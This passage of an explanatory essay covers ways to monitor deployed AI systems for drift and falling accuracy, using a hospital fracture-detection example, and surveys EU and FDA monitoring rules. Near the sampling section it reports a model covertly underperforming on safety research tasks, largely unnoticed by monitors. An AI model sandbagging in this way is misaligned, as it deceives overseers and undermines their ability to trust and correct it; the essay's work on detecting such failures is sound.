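If the images have not changed, new images resemble old ones about as much as old ones resemble each other, so the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but only 0.6 between them, the result is 0.4. A statistical test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

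Kore and colleagues tried this on 239,235 chest X-rays that a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, had taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. They used an AI model to detect 14 conditions in the images. The most sensitive monitor compared both the compressed images and the model's outputs with earlier ones. It detected a change when the first wave of COVID-19 began and another when the wave ended, though with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the conditions, stayed about the same throughout.

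The researchers rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but a hospital mainly wants to detect harm. The steady AUC may mean that the drift did this model little harm, or that the average hid some harm. When the researchers simulated an increase in patients from one hospital site, overall performance measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions were more sensitive. Scores for known conditions also exclude any new disease that a model was never built to find and may report as normal.

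The monitor needed many images to detect a change. In one simulation, the researchers gradually raised the share of male patients. With 500 images, the test never came close to detecting the change, and with 4,000 it detected it only after a 40% increase. The hospital would take four weeks to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a small clinic could take months. Sensitivity also varied for reasons the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 raised an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase.

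Comparing inputs assumes that harmful changes alter the images and that changes in the images are worth investigating. If radiologists start counting tiny chips of bone as fractures, the system's accuracy falls but the images don't change. A new scanner that produces brighter images could set off the alarm even if the system read them perfectly. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitors for chest X-rays, therefore separates changes that a test can detect from those that affect the task and those that do harm.

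### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the accuracy

A better monitor would estimate accuracy itself. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is impossible from unlabelled data without assumptions about what has changed.

To see why, suppose the X-ray system simply reports "fracture" whenever it finds a dark line across the bone. In the launch week, 140 of the 1,000 images show a line, and 95 of those show a fracture. In a later week, 320 images show a line. The hospital could explain the increase in two ways.

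Icy pavements may have caused more fractures, while broken and unbroken bones look the same as before. Researchers call this label shift. Alternatively, the hospital may be seeing a different mix of patients, so lines are more common, but a line is as likely as before to be a fracture. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs that doesn't affect their relation to the right answers.

| | Launch week | Later week, label shift | Later week, covariate shift |
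|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of "fracture" | 140 | 320 | 320 |
| Of these, right | 95 | 285 | 217 |
| Reports of "no fracture" | 860 | 680 | 680 |
| Of these, right | 855 | 665 | 676 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 89.3% |

Both explanations fit the same images and the same reports from the system, but the system meets the hospital's threshold under only one of them. No analysis of the unlabelled images can show which explanation is correct. If the meaning of "fracture" may also have changed, the system's accuracy could have any value.

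Someone who knows which kind of shift has occurred can do much better. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a way to detect quickly, without any right answers, that a condition has become more or less common, provided that only its frequency has changed. Under that assumption, the hospital can also work out what share of its X-rays are of broken bones. A system that finds 95% of fractures and raises false alarms on 5% of unbroken bones will report fractures at a rate of 5% plus 90% of that share. If it reports fractures on 32% of X-rays, the true share is (32% − 5%)/90%, or 30%.

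Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how probable each answer is for each input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could choose the likeliest answer to every X-ray without the system, so in this sense finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Therefore, no single method can work for every kind of shift.

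An accuracy estimate made without new labels depends on an assumption about how the data have shifted. The method may be conditionally reliable in Goldman's sense, but a doctor who relies on the estimate also needs a reason to believe the assumption, and the unlabelled data cannot provide one.

### Using the system's confidence or a second model

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. The hospital could estimate the system's accuracy by averaging these scores, but Garg and colleagues note that scores that match a neural network's accuracy on familiar data seldom match it on unfamiliar data. They propose average thresholded confidence, a method that depends less on each score being the true probability that the answer is right.

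The system's error rate at launch is 5%, so the hospital takes X-rays with known answers and finds the score that exactly 5% of them fall below. Suppose that score is 0.70. Each week, the hospital uses the share of new X-rays that score below 0.70 as its estimate of the error rate. If 120 out of 1,000 score below it, the estimated accuracy is 88%. The low-scoring X-rays don't have to be the ones the system misreads, as long as their number rises and falls with the number of errors.

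In tests on many image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. However, the method misses cases in which a system is confidently wrong. For example, if a scanner's new software smoothed away fine lines, broken bones would look intact, and the system might report "no fracture" with high confidence.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, instead train a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than the original task. The second model might learn that the X-ray system does badly with children without being able to read a child's X-ray itself.

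The hospital would use X-rays with known answers to choose a cut-off above which most of the second model's warnings are right. Suppose it then warns about 45 X-rays a week, and the system has misread 36 of them. The warnings catch 72% of the system's 50 errors, and 20% of the warnings are false. Once the cut-off is set, the hospital only has to count warnings and apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the share of X-rays that trigger a warning instead of to the error rate.

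Amoukou and colleagues' method can limit false alarms if false warnings do not become more common than they were at launch. In the example, there would be at most nine false warnings a week on average. If the hospital averaged 120 warnings a week, an average of at least 111 would then be real errors, and the system's accuracy would be below 90%. But if the second model gave false warnings about every image from a new scanner, the alarm could also be false.

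The researchers tested this step on four sets of records, including house prices, bicycle hire and credit applications. They removed most examples of some group from a model's training data and later gradually brought that group back. The second models predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation, but they still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. In almost all tests, fewer than a quarter of their warnings were false.

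These tests somewhat favoured the method, because every shift brought in more cases from a group on which the first model performed poorly. A second model cannot detect errors unlike those in its training data. For example, if the definition of a fracture changed to include chips of bone, it would still give about 45 warnings a week, even though the first model would be making more errors.

Instead of predicting errors, a hospital can have a second system read the same X-rays and track how often the two disagree. Suppose each system is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 9.5% of X-rays. If the first system's accuracy falls to 90%, they disagree on 14%. At 1,000 X-rays a week, disagreements would rise from 95 to 140. The hospital could see this rise without knowing any of the right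 answers, but it would not know which system had got worse.

This check fails if both systems make the same new mistake. For example, smoothed images could fool both, making them agree more than before. Shared errors are common among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Amoukou and colleagues add that monitors based on disagreement or confidence can work well in practice but come with no guarantee, since the correlations they depend on do not always hold.

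Grading by another model is a common way to monitor language models, whose answers are often too long and varied to compare with an answer key. Suppose a grading model rejects 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, it rejects about 93, and if 10% are wrong, it rejects 135. The raw rejection rate overstates the error rate in both cases, but an organisation that knows the grader's own error rates can correct for them:

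error rate = (share rejected − 5%) / (90% − 5%).

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose the number of wrong answers doubles from 50 to 100, and all the new errors are of a kind that the grader mistakes for right answers. The grader then rejects 45 of the old errors, none of the new ones and 45 right answers, for a total of 90, which is slightly fewer than before the errors doubled.

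### Repeating a test and comparing outputs

A hospital can also keep 1,000 old X-rays with known answers and run them through the system every week. The images never change, so any change in the results must come from the system. If the program normally gives the same output for the same image, even one changed reading is a sign that someone has altered the software or a fault has developed.

The test assumes that developers have not trained the system on these images, and that test images pass through the same machines as patients' images. It cannot detect changes outside the system. For example, a new scanner could make half of this week's readings wrong while the system still scored 95% on the archive.

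Users of a language model can also detect changes without knowing any right answers, by comparing its outputs over time. Many models give varying answers to the same question, so users have to ask each question repeatedly. Suppose a model answered "yes" to a question 70 times out of 100 last month and 50 times out of 100 this month. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about once in 250 such comparisons.

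In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin extended this idea to free text. They used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare answers from companies that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the versions Meta had published. With an average of ten answers per question, their best simple test typically detected about 77% of their deliberate alterations. They also used it to find that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published model.

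Such a test can detect that a supplier has changed a model, but not whether the change made it better or worse. It can also miss a decline if the comparison is too coarse. Suppose the hospital only tracks how many fractures the system reports. In the launch week, the system finds 95 of 100 fractures and raises 45 false alarms, so it makes 140 reports. If it later finds only 65 and raises 75 false alarms, it still makes 140 reports, but its accuracy has fallen to 89%.

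For AI agents, the closest equivalent is to repeat the same tasks on a schedule, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. A change in the number of steps or failed actions may be an early sign of decline even if the success rate stays the same, though an agent that takes fewer steps might have become more efficient.

### Checking a random sample

The only substitute that measures current accuracy without assumptions about the shift is to obtain some right answers. Suppose radiologists check 100 randomly chosen readings a week for four weeks and find 20 errors in 400. The estimated error rate is 5%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

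1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

The true rate is therefore probably between about 3% and 7%, well below the hospital's 10% limit. Halving the margin of error would require four times as many checks. At three minutes each, 400 checks take 20 hours and 1,600 take 80.

An audit of this size can show that a good system meets the threshold, but it is too small to settle borderline cases. With 32 errors in 400 readings, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a range of 5.3% to 10.7%, so the system could be on either side of the threshold. The audit also includes few of the most important mistakes. If the system misses five fractures a week, a sample of 400 readings will include about two of them on average. If the number of misses doubles, the sample will include about four, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

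Error estimates for small groups are also imprecise. About 40 of the 400 X-rays will show children, for whom the system's error rate is 14%, and the margin of error for that group is nearly 11 points. If the hospital instead checked 200 children and 200 adults, the margin for children would shrink to about 5 points, while the margin for the overall rate would grow only from 2.1 to 2.5 points.

The hospital must then weight the two results by the groups' real shares of patients. With error rates of 14% for children and 4% for adults, the sample would contain about 36 errors, an unweighted rate of 9%. But only one patient in ten is a child, so the correct overall rate is 5%. If children later make up three patients in ten, the correct rate rises to 7%, but the old weights will still give 5%. Kore and colleagues warn that an audit can lose its validity if the hospital doesn't adjust its sampling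 when its patients change. Comparing inputs can reveal that the weights are out of date.

The checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a radiologist is wrong about 3% of X-rays, independently of the system. If the system is wrong on 5%, the radiologist will disagree with it on 7.7%, so the system will look worse than it is. If the radiologist sees the system's answers first and tends to accept them, the system will look better than it is. For doubtful cases, the hospital may need a second radiologist or a CT scan, and some faint fractures will become visible only as they heal.

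A random sample, like a chart of all errors, can hide errors that cluster in a small class of cases. Suppose an AI agent fails at half of 20 tasks of one kind and at 5% of 980 other tasks. A random sample of 400 of these tasks will contain about four failures of the first kind and roughly 20 other failures.

Failures can depend on a task's subject as well as its difficulty. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse on one class of tasks than on comparable ones. The company's monitors mostly missed this.

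An auditor can look for such a pattern by sampling each class of task separately, or by giving the model pairs of tasks that differ only in the suspected feature. A good record on other tasks is evidence about a different type of process, so it would not justify believing the model's results on the affected class.

### Who has to monitor, and what an alarm should trigger

An alarm is useful only if people know what to do about it. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* notes that current guidance ties monitoring in health care to a clinical and operational response that the organisation has declared. The hospital could decide in advance that any alarm about its images will lead to an immediate audit of 400 readings. Until the audit is finished, radiologists would read every X-ray and the hospital would suspend the verdict of reliability.

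With 20 errors, the whole range would be below 10% and the hospital could resume normal use. With 60, the range would be 11.5% to 18.5% and the hospital should stop using the system. With 32, it would have to check more X-rays. Kore and colleagues likewise recommend using drift detection to decide when to pay for new labels.

The European Union's AI Act places the main duty to monitor on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data from users and other sources throughout a system's lifetime. It also requires a monitoring plan, but sets no minimum accuracy, minimum sample size or time limit for noticing a decline. Article 26 requires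 organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it too and inform the provider of problems.

The amending law that changed the timetable, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. In the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements for the first group were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). The European Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The original law required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026.

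It is less clear when Article 72 itself begins to apply to medical devices, because it is outside the chapter that the amendment postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it as applying to them since 2 August 2026. But Article 72 requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2028, so it is hard to see what providers would have to do before then.

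The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private hospital that bought its X-ray system in 2026 might therefore never be able to rely on these rules.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers must normally report one within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died, and must then investigate and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since medical-device law has its own rules for reporting harm. Incident reports are better suited to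 grave errors than to gradual decline, because a fall in accuracy from 95% to 89% might cause no single injury that anyone could trace to the system.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices, but much of its policy on their later performance is guidance that is still developing. Its final guidance of August 2025 covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned. If they do, and the device remains safe and effective, they don't need a new application for each change to an approved device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The report also notes that the FDA's recommendations are not binding. A hospital's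 system can therefore change without a new review, so it is important for the hospital to read the manufacturer's notices.

A broader draft from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI device, including monitoring after sale. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA planned to finalise it. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the "B-list", its second tier of priorities. AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

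The FDA has also asked for advice on which measures to use in real clinics and on the role of expert review, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which again covered monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

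Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that there are now over 1,600 FDA-authorised AI devices but no central system for tracking how they perform in use. The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to develop one. Such a system could pool evidence from many hospitals. If 50 hospitals each checked 100 random readings a week from the same product, their 5,000 readings would be enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. That average could still hide a failure at one hospital with an unusual scanner.

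The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far concentrated on identifying what makes monitoring difficult. According to NIST, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sorts monitoring into categories and lists gaps, barriers and open questions. It quotes practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on which methods to use. Many of the people responsible for monitoring AI systems evidently do not yet know how best to do it.
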